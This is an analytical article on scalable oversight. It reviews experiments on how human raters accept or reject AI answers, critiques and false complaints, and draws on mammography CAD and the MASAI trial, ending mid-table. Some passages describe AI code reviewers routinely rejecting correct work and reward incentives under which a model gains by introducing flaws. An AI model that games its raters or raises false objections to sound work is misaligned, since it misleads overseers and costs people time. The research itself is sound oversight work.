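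Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, the person gets 55% right. A model gets 70% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person defers to the model on exactly those questions, without evaluating any of its arguments, together they get 82% right.

In the reanalysis, people whose final answer to a factual exam question was correct had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose answer was wrong. The gap was larger in a replication, at 3.6 and 5.8. This is only weak evidence that people succeeded by deferring to the model, because a hard question is likely to produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on reading-comprehension questions.

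They then ran an experiment on topics that participants would know little about. The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

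Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its direct answer.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well participants judged the model's answers. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a hit rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. These rates give a d' of 0.60 and a c of 0.62, so participants were about as reluctant to disagree with the model as the raters who saw the Google DeepMind assistant's reasoning and verdicts.

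If the model had been right only half the time, and participants had still accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates they did, they would have answered about 60% of the questions correctly, only five points better than they did alone. So most of their improvement came from trusting a model that was usually right.

Even the 72 successes did not all come from good judgement. In 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, even though it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In another 12, participants learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere or seem to have chosen the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. This would be harder with a model that makes consistent mistakes.

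### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants also read a model-written argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. Their final answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more from first to final answer.

Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were also significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding loss when it was right, which suggests that these participants had not simply become more skeptical of all its answers. If the two groups did equally well when the model was right, the overall difference implies that those who read both arguments caught about 45% of the model's wrong answers, while the others caught about 30%. This would mean they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although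 the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

The debate in the Google DeepMind experiment produced no such gain over working alone. The two results are compatible because Recchia and colleagues compared people who had read both arguments with people who had only talked to the model. In both experiments, people who saw both sides deferred less than people who saw one side. Neither experiment shows that two opposing arguments are better than no help.

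### When more checking does not help

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly.

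Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that differed between the options. Like critiques, these questions direct the reader to possible weaknesses, but the reader still has to find out whether there is a mistake.

The suggestions did not make participants more accurate. Those who received them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, not a significant difference. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers thought only about 40% would send a non-expert in a useful direction. A separate group of ten people who did the same research without any AI help scored 73%, though the group was too small for more than a rough comparison.

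These accuracies are a poor measure of how well participants judged the model. Someone with no ability to detect GPT-4's mistakes can score 75% by accepting every answer. Someone who rejects 26% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 74%, with a d' of about 0.64. Someone who rejects 56% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones also scores 74%, but with a d' of about 0.99. This third person would be the most useful for catching errors, although all three have nearly the same accuracy.

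Participants' stated confidence is more informative. On average, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and participants may have trusted its conclusion more each time they confirmed one of them.

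The suggestions did not correct this tendency. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants with and without suggestions moved towards its answer by about the same amount, but when it was right, those with suggestions moved towards it less. This exploratory result suggests that the extra help made people doubt correct answers more without making them better at catching wrong ones.

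## How often do raters accept a model's false complaints, and why?

Over-acceptance means adopting a model's false complaint that the rater would not have made alone. Researchers can measure it as a rate:

over-acceptance rate = false suggestions adopted / false suggestions shown

The rate at which raters accept the critic's false complaints is a_i in the model of assistance described earlier. Strictly, an experimenter should subtract the false complaints that raters would have made anyway. If raters accept 30 of 100 false complaints, and unaided raters make 5 of the same complaints, the critic is responsible for 25.

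The rate at which raters accept false complaints means little without the rate at which they accept valid ones, because a rater who accepts both equally often can't tell them apart.

The total number of false complaints doesn't show how often raters accept false suggestions, because it leaves out the ones they saw and rejected. In the 2022 summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, AI help added 0.16 false complaints per misleading summary. If labelers wrote as many false complaints of their own with help as without it, they accepted 16% of false suggestions if they saw one per summary, or 4% if they saw four. If their own false complaints instead fell by half, as their own complaints did in general, more of the total came from the critic, and the rates rise to about 28% and 7%.

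The share of all suggestions that raters keep isn't enough to work out how often they accept false ones, either. The developers studied by Tufano and colleagues kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in GPT-4's reviews, or 81% of all the issues. (The 89% given earlier is the average of each review's share.) If 30% of GPT-4's issues were false, the developers must have kept at least 36% of the false ones, but if fewer than 19% were false, they could have deleted every one.

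### Experiments in which the researchers knew the advice was wrong

Three experiments published in 2026 come closer to measuring over-acceptance, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong. One tested scores with written reasons, another tested suggested legal categories, and the third tested suggested answers to questions, but none tested critiques of code or text.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied an AI judge, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing the AI's score and reasons for each quality. They then marked how far they agreed with the AI on a scale from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The instructions included a warning that the AI could be wrong.

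The researchers secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After they discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained, 17 of them too harsh and 9 too generous. They compared these with 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of a reference score. In the table, an expert who marked their agreement as 1 or 2 counts as disagreeing. The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

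| Score shown | Expert judgements | Experts disagreed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, too harsh | 204 | 40% | 1.03 |
| Planted, too generous | 108 | 51% | 1.31 |
| All planted errors | 312 | 44% | 1.13 |
| Correct | 960 | 10% | – |

The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well, but they wanted strong evidence before disagreeing (c is about 0.72). They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off.

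Experts who did not disagree with a score had not necessarily accepted it, since a mark of 3 was not an endorsement. Experts revised their own score in 21% of the cases with a planted error. In 17% of those revisions, or about 4% of all cases with a planted error, they moved towards the false score and away from the reference. When the AI was right, experts made a helpful revision in 16% of cases.

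The 4% over-acceptance rate is low, but it may not apply to raters reading critiques. The experts had already chosen a score, and keeping it took no effort. The researchers had also excluded errors that an expert could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video. Finally, they describe replacing the scores, and if they left the written reasons unchanged, a mismatch between the two could have revealed some errors.

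The 17 harsh scores are the closest any of the three experiments came to giving raters deliberately false complaints. The condition proposed earlier, in which every critique is false, would do that.

### One suggestion compared with arguments for and against

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Each feed had ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and participants had to choose the legal category that an illegal post fell under. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one category highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several categories, with none highlighted.

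For each participant with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the AI was wrong, the version with arguments on both sides gave stronger arguments for the wrong category, so both versions pointed to the same mistake. In the table, choosing the correct category when the AI was wrong counts as a hit, and choosing an incorrect category when the AI was right counts as a false alarm.

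| Form of help | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One highlighted suggestion | 46.0% | 86.7% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Arguments for and against | 74.0% | 82.0% | 1.56 | 0.14 |

At most 54% of the people who saw one highlighted suggestion adopted a wrong suggestion. The true figure may be lower, because some could have rejected the suggestion and chosen a different wrong category.

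People who saw arguments on both sides were more willing to depart from the AI's preferred category, and they were also better at telling when to do so. Their d' was higher by 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.23 if a participant's two answers are treated as independent. But the researchers both added the arguments and removed the highlight, so either change may have produced the benefit.

The experiment cannot show whether AI help makes people report harmless posts more often, because the researchers excluded participants who did so. Better categories did not lead to milder action. When the AI suggested an overly broad category, 91.7% of participants with arguments on both sides chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those with one suggestion, but this difference could be due to chance.

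### Why accuracy can hide over-acceptance

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could improve on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions included science problems, fact-finding, reading comprehension and judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, one group of raters did not see the model's answers, and another saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

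| Model's own answer | Raters without suggestions | Raters with two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct |

Suggestions clearly helped raters when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from cases where the model's second suggestion was correct. The researchers found that raters tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

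Wrong suggestions did not lower raters' average accuracy, but raters may still have accepted them. Without suggestions, raters already answered four in five of these questions incorrectly, and a rater who replaces one wrong answer with the model's wrong answer scores the same. To measure over-acceptance, the researchers would have to report how often raters gave each wrong suggestion as their answer, and how often unaided raters gave that same answer.

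A critic's false complaint can also change a rater's reason for a verdict without changing the verdict. A rater who would have rejected a sound program for one mistaken reason may instead reject it for the critic's mistaken reason, so the developer receives a different false complaint.

### Does it matter whether the critique is already in the form?

The design of the review form determines whether raters accept or reject a critic's comments by default. Developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues started with GPT-4's comments already in the form, so acceptance was the default, and they kept most of them. In the summary experiment, rejection was the default because labelers had to press a button to add a critique. They used roughly one of the eight or so critiques they saw for each summary.

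This large contrast can't be attributed to the form alone, because the critics, tasks and raters also differed. The summary critic often repeated itself, so labelers had no reason to adopt every critique. People can also reject text already in the form, as the contractors often did in the experiment by McAleese and colleagues.

Work on machine translation gives further evidence that pre-filling need not cause much harm. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, studied people who mark errors in a translation and then score it. The researchers pre-filled possible errors using a tool meant to miss as few as possible. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, evaluation quality stayed the same, and the researchers found little sign that people simply followed the tool. But people can quickly check a marked phrase against the original sentence,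 while checking a claim about a program's behavior may take much longer.

The effort of rejecting a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-made annotations of emissions tables. Some had to supply the right value whenever they marked an annotation as wrong. They corrected fewer annotations than the others, missed more errors and wrongly changed fewer correct entries, as would happen if they had a stricter criterion for rejecting the AI's work. Similarly, requiring raters to give a reason for deleting a comment would probably lead them to keep more false complaints, while requiring a reason for keeping a comment would probably lead them to drop more valid ones.

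A critique might also draw readers towards its overall opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a machine learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four readers, their closer agreement could easily be chance.

### Confidence scores

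Showing raters the model's confidence score could help them decide which suggestions to check, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the link between confidence and correctness depends heavily on the task. On their low-confidence questions from all eight datasets, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On the questions about deceptive AI behavior, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because the model's right and wrong answers had the same range of confidence.

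Raters may also defer to a model that expresses uncertainty, as they did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of its helpfulness scores, because no group saw the same critiques without the scores.

### The cost of disproving a plausible claim

Confirming a complaint is often easier than refuting it. A reviewer can check a claim that a function crashes on an empty list by running it once. But if the critic claims that the function may fail under some unusual sequence of calls, the reviewer has to rule out many sequences before they can safely delete the comment.

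Suppose a rater expects a share p of suggestions to be valid, and a check always reveals the truth. Without a check, the rater can keep the suggestion and risk a false complaint, or delete it and risk losing a valid one. Checking is worthwhile only if

cost of checking < the smaller of (1 − p) × cost of a false complaint and p × cost of a lost valid one

Suppose either mistake is as bad as losing ten minutes of work. A check is then worth up to four minutes if 60% of suggestions are valid, but only up to one minute if 90% are, because keeping every suggestion would rarely be wrong.

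A better critic can therefore lead raters to accept more false complaints. Suppose a critic makes ten suggestions and each takes three minutes to check. With the weaker critic, the rater checks all ten and removes the four false ones. With the better critic, the rater keeps all ten without checking, including one false one. The over-acceptance rate rises from zero (none of four) to 100% (one of one), even though it was reasonable not to check.

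The 2026 experiments fit the idea that people accept false suggestions when they are hard to refute. Sekwenz and colleagues found that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most when they were close to the right legal category, such as incitement instead of hate speech. The odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high when the wrong suggestion was plainly irrelevant. Xu and colleagues report that on tedious tasks, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

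AI reviewers raise many plausible objections to sound work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate prompts could make this more common or lead to persuasive explanations that did not support the verdict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) also found that models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs.

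More recent critics often supply evidence, which makes their claims easier to check but does not prove that the work is flawed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 of the 232 reviews in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a patch included either a specific input and its result or a command the model had run. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 described a real defect that the official fix also had, and only one described a defect that did not occur.

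A rater could reject a patch that the benchmark counts as correct because of an objection that is true but irrelevant. An over-acceptance rate based only on invented problems would miss such rejections, so experimenters also need to measure how often raters reject acceptable work for this reason.

### Expertise and the expectation of flaws

Raters who lack the relevant knowledge may be unable to tell a valid complaint from a false one. In one biology video, the narration placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. Dong and colleagues' AI judge caught the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one said they did not know enough biology to judge it. If the AI had instead objected to a correct explanation, the same experts might not have been able to reject the objection either.

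The three 2026 experiments do not show how much expertise would help, because none compared experts and novices on the same false suggestions. The teaching experts changed their judgments to match few of the planted errors, while members of the public often adopted a wrong legal category, but the tasks and procedures differed too much to show that expertise was the reason.

Raters may also accept doubtful complaints because they think their job is to find fault. The instructions in the summary experiment could easily have given them that impression. The teaching experts disagreed with 40% of the scores that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous, as they might if they tolerated false criticism more than false praise. But with only 17 harsh scores and 9 generous ones, the difference may be due to the particular errors the researchers planted. A better test would be to tell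 some raters that most of the work is sound, tell others that most of it is flawed, and give both groups the same false complaints.

In *Bias in the Loop*, people with more negative views of AI made more corrections, including more unnecessary ones. With critique assistance, a rater who distrusts AI may object to more of the AI's work but also believe less of what the critic says about it. The accuracy of the first few annotations in that experiment did not affect how people treated later ones, so a few obvious mistakes at the start may not be enough to make raters careful.

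### Do remedies work?

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the AI's, but reviewers who do this can still adopt false suggestions. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered alone before they talked to GPT-3.5, yet the average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

Participants shifted less when the model was wrong. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong. The teaching experts also judged before seeing the AI's opinion, and they seldom moved towards a false score. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's opinion from the start, so neither can show how much judging first reduced over-acceptance.

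The evidence for showing both sides is stronger, because two experiments compared it directly with showing one side. In the experiment on illegal posts, showing both sides raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right, though the drop could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that showing both sides improves overall accuracy unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People also took longer to decide when shown both sides, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204 when the AI was right.

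In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read arguments for both answers also deferred less to the model. But the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. Their Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other participants (lower is better). Seeing both sides may help people catch a model's mistakes but make them worse at judging how sure they should be.

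The equivalent for critique assistance would be to show each criticism with the best argument against it. That could help a rater reject false complaints, but it doubles the reading and may also lead the rater to reject valid ones.

Offering people money for careful questioning had no clear effect. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model improved an AI's accuracy. These participants were not significantly more accurate than the others, and they did not defer significantly less.

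Another approach is to filter out false suggestions before raters see them. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a tool for finding AI review comments that have no basis in the code. In tests on projects at the software company Atlassian, the tool scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and cost less than one US cent per check. Its assessments agreed with developers' reactions to the comments in 67% of cases. The researchers did not measure whether filtering changed how many false comments developers accepted.

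Filtering could raise the over-acceptance rate, the share of false complaints that raters accept, even as it reduces the number they accept. Suppose a critic makes 100 false complaints, 70 crude and 30 plausible, and raters accept 10% of the crude ones and 50% of the plausible ones. They accept 22 in total. If a filter removes 60 of the crude complaints and 5 of the plausible ones, 35 remain, and raters accept 13 or 14 of them. The rate rises from 22% to 39% because most of the remaining complaints are plausible and so harder to recognize as false, but the developer still receives about 40% fewer false complaints.

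## What have medical screening and laboratory studies of machine-aided detection shown?

Since the late 1990s, radiologists screening for breast cancer have used software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Most of these mammograms show no cancer, so researchers can count false alarms as well as hits, which the experiments on critiques mostly could not do. Researchers check the radiologists' readings against biopsies and later diagnoses rather than another reader's opinion.

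A hit here is a woman with cancer whom radiologists recall for further tests, and a false alarm is a healthy woman whom they recall. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but in this section, as before, sensitivity means d'.

### Early software that marked suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides what to do about each mark. US regulators approved it in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

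In a 2003 reading test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women with and without CAD. Earlier screening had missed cancers in 31 of the women. With CAD, 17 of the 19 radiologists found more of the cancers, but all 19 recalled more women.

The first large study of CAD in everyday practice, led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund the study. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), CAD led to 32% more recalls and 20% more biopsies, with no clear effect on early detection of cancer.

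The table compares the two studies, with d' and c calculated from the published rates. The rows for the American facilities cover the seven that introduced CAD.

| Study and condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test, no CAD | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reading test, with CAD | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| American facilities, before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
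| American facilities, after CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |

In both studies, d' hardly changed and c fell, as we would expect if the radiologists had only loosened their criterion. Someone who looked only at the hit rates in the reading test would have concluded that CAD helped radiologists find almost a third more cancers.

The extra recalls were also much less likely than the usual ones to lead to a cancer diagnosis. Fenton's team estimated that CAD caused 156 false recalls for each additional woman diagnosed, so only 1 in 157 of the extra recalls, or about 0.6%, found cancer, compared with about 4% of recalls before CAD.

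The American result is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because radiologists used CAD to read the mammograms of only 156 women with cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d' runs from about −0.3 to +0.25. Other things may also have changed at the seven facilities when they introduced the software. But a separate analysis of all 43 facilities, which adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists across facilities, found significantly lower overall accuracy with CAD. A follow-up in 2011 again found more false alarms and no increase in the hit rate.

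The software's marks gave radiologists very little information about which women had cancer. In the reading test, it marked something on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women (82%), but it marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 women who had it. NIH reports that in practice radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. A radiologist who recalls women more readily because of such marks will mostly recall healthy women.

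Some of the additional cancers detected may also have mattered little. After the seven facilities introduced CAD, the share of detected cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts rose from 28% to 37%. Some of these cancers never become dangerous, and finding one of those is comparable to flagging a trivial flaw in a piece of work.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest recent evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, radiologists used an AI system called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the recalls. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*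 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the cancers that appeared later. The table combines the two reports, with the numbers of later cancers and the values of d' calculated from published rates.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
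| Cancers that appeared before the next screening or within two years | 93 | 82 |
| Hit rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d' | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

This pattern is consistent with higher sensitivity (d'). If the radiologists had only loosened their criterion, reaching a hit rate of 80.5% would have meant more than 1,300 false alarms instead of 772. The gain in d' is modest, however, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.4.

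The contrast with CAD is clearer in marginal precision, the number of additional cancers found per additional recall. Radiologists with AI support recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers than those without it, a marginal precision of 92%. Without AI, 25.5% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The 92% is imprecise because the true difference in false alarms could be as large as 84, but even then about half of the additional recalls would have been correct.

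The hit rates depend on which cancers the researchers could count. Women whom radiologists consider healthy don't get biopsies, so a missed cancer enters the figures only if it appears later. The AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, although two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and that difference of 11 could be due to chance.

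Some of the remaining 65 may reflect chance differences between the groups. Others may be cancers that would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. If the group without AI had 65 similar undetected cancers, its true hit rate was only 62%, and AI support helped more than the published figures suggest. If those 65 cancers would never have caused harm, AI support raised the hit rate for the cancers that mattered from 74% to only about 77%.

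The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. Radiologists in each group found three non-invasive cancers of the milk ducts of the least aggressive kind.

### What differed besides the software

Better software probably explains part of the difference between the American study and MASAI, but the two also organized the reading differently. The American facilities added the software's marks to their existing routine. In MASAI, the AI also gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. This reserved second readings for the women most likely to have cancer and reduced the total number of readings by 44%.

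The marks were also more selective, appearing only on examinations that scored 8 or more, which by design were roughly the riskiest 30%. Radiologists had to read the images without marks first and turn the marks on at the end, much as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review, but they could see the risk score from the start.

Hernström and colleagues wanted low scores to make radiologists more reluctant to recall a woman and high scores to make them less reluctant, an influence they call a "beneficial bias". This deliberately applies the contingent-criterion account, and could explain some of the gain in d' even if no radiologist got better at reading an image. MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the second readings together, so it cannot show how much of its gain came from each.

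The radiologists used their own judgment about the AI's warnings. They were told to recall the women with the highest AI scores, about 1.2% of examinations, unless the finding was obviously a false positive, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The false-alarm rate would have been much higher if they had recalled all of them.

Other studies support the idea that results depend on how the software is used. Hernström and colleagues cite two, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist with AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that different software or a different way of using it could explain the gap. Even the older CAD software did better when tested as a replacement for a second reader than in the study by Fenton's team, which examined what happened when facilities introduced it. *Single reading with computer-aided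 detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes an English trial of 31,057 women in which one radiologist with CAD achieved results comparable to those of two, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*.

The radiologists in MASAI may also have learned to use the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports interim results for the first 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%. The gain over the whole trial was 29%, so it must have been about 60% among the last 26,000 women. That difference could be chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to the AI and may have trusted it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings.

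### How far people fall short of the best combination

The screening studies do not show how much better radiologists could have done with the same software. Laboratory studies can measure this, because the experimenter decides how good the aid is. In the experiments by Bartlett and McCarley with blue and orange speckles, the aid had a d' of 3. In two of the three experiments, it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. If the person and the aid err independently, someone who weighs both kinds of evidence as well as possible achieves

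d'(best) = √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)²)

The limit is higher for an aid that gives numbers than for one that gives only a yes-or-no signal, because the numbers carry more information. Participants had a d' of about 2.0 on their own, and combining their judgments with the aid's in the best way would have raised it to about 3.6. They reached about 2.6, about a third of the possible gain.

Unlike the radiologists with CAD, these participants made fewer errors of both kinds. In the first experiment, they called 82% of orange images orange without the aid and 90% with it, while the share of blue images they called orange fell from 14% to 10%. Their sensitivity rose, and their overall criterion changed little.

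The participants gave the aid too little weight. They also seem to have ignored its numbers, since d' rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments where the aid gave numbers and by 0.55 in the one where it did not. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference. Participants knew how accurate the aid was and learned after every image whether they had been right, so lack of information does not obviously explain the result. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of using the numbers.

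Later experiments found similar shortfalls. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the result with a more realistic search task. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid presented its judgement, but this did not change how people relied on it.

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports that people came close to the best possible performance only when the aid was nearly useless. But *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis on the same problem, points out that the best strategy with a useless aid is to ignore it, so a person who gives it little attention will look efficient.

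The radiologists with CAD appear to have made the opposite mistake and given too much weight to poor marks. The consequences of errors may explain the difference. A participant who wrongly overrules the aid about a speckled image loses a few points at most, while a radiologist who dismisses a mark may miss a cancer. The laboratory aid also gave one verdict per image, whereas CAD often marked several places on the same mammogram, which gave the radiologist several chances to become suspicious.

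### Why written critiques may work differently

Unlike a mark on a mammogram, which only shows the radiologist where to look, a written critique gives an argument that may persuade the rater even if it is wrong. The mammography and laboratory studies cannot show how often people accept a convincing false argument, because the aids gave no arguments. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor has to piece together a diagnosis from scattered information, from tasks in which software flags findings. Checking a claim about how a long program behaves is at least as close to open-ended reasoning as to reviewing flagged findings.

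Bartlett and McCarley also generated the aid's evidence separately from the colors in each image, so a misleading image did not make the aid more likely to err. A critic and a rater read the same text and may make the same mistakes, so the laboratory shortfall of 1.00 does not mean that raters fail to use as much of what a critic offers.

The right answer is also harder to establish for code and text than for cancer screening. Pathologists can examine tissue to find out whether a recalled woman has cancer, but there is no agreed list of the flaws in a program or summary. A missing comment may be a flaw to one reviewer and irrelevant to another, and a program's unusual behavior may be what the customer asked for.

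The precision of recalls cannot be compared directly with that of complaints about code, because few of the women screened have cancer, while most or all of the items in the critique experiments were flawed. With AI support in MASAI, 30.5% of recalls were correct, but the figure would have been about 98% if half of the women had had cancer. Further tests usually reveal that a recall was false, but a false complaint may not be checked after a rater accepts it.

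## What does the answer change for training and overseeing AI systems?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code review at OpenAI, Trębacz describes the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Proposed methods include critique assistance and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge.

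It matters in training whether critiques make raters more discerning or only readier to complain, because ratings become rewards and training shifts the model toward behavior that earns more reward. It also matters in everyday use, where a person acts on each complaint and loses time on the false ones.

### What a flaw costs the trained model

Suppose a developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a rater flags an answer. A sound answer incurs the penalty with probability F and a flawed one with probability H. By introducing a flaw, the model therefore raises its expected penalty by

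penalty × (H − F)

For the rater in the running example, this gives:

| Situation | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Looser criterion, same sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Higher sensitivity, no extra false alarms | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 10 points, the model loses 3, 3.8 or 5 points on average for a flaw, depending on the rater. Suppose the flaw also adds 3.5 points elsewhere, perhaps because raters like a confident guess better than an admission of uncertainty. The flaw then raises the model's total score under the unaided rater but lowers it under the other two. If the flaw adds 4.5 points, it lowers the total only under the rater with higher sensitivity.

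Loosening helps here because the unaided rater was too reluctant to flag answers. But with d' at 1.03, H − F never exceeds about 0.39, which the rater reaches by flagging 70% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones. Loosening further raises F more than H. If the rater flags 90% of flawed answers and 60% of sound ones, H − F is back at 0.30.

The developer could instead double the penalty, which would double the cost of a flaw under any rater. It would also double the penalties that fall on sound answers by chance, so the training signal would be no clearer. The number of ratings needed to detect that flawed answers earn less is proportional to

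[H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)] / (H − F)²

Compared with the unaided rater, a looser threshold for flagging alone reduces that number by a little over a fifth, and a better ability to tell flawed work from sound work reduces it by almost two-thirds. The developer could get the smaller reduction just by telling raters to flag more readily.

### How readily should a rater flag?

The value of H − F does not depend on how common flaws are, but someone who acts on every flag has to take that into account. Suppose that 5% of answers are flawed and that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. By the rule for an ideal observer given earlier, the best criterion is a likelihood ratio of

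β = (0.95 / 0.05) × (1 / 10) = 1.9

The unaided rater's criterion, about 2.2, is close to this, while the loosened criterion, about 1.3, is too low. In the table, a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

| For 1,000 answers, 50 of them flawed | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
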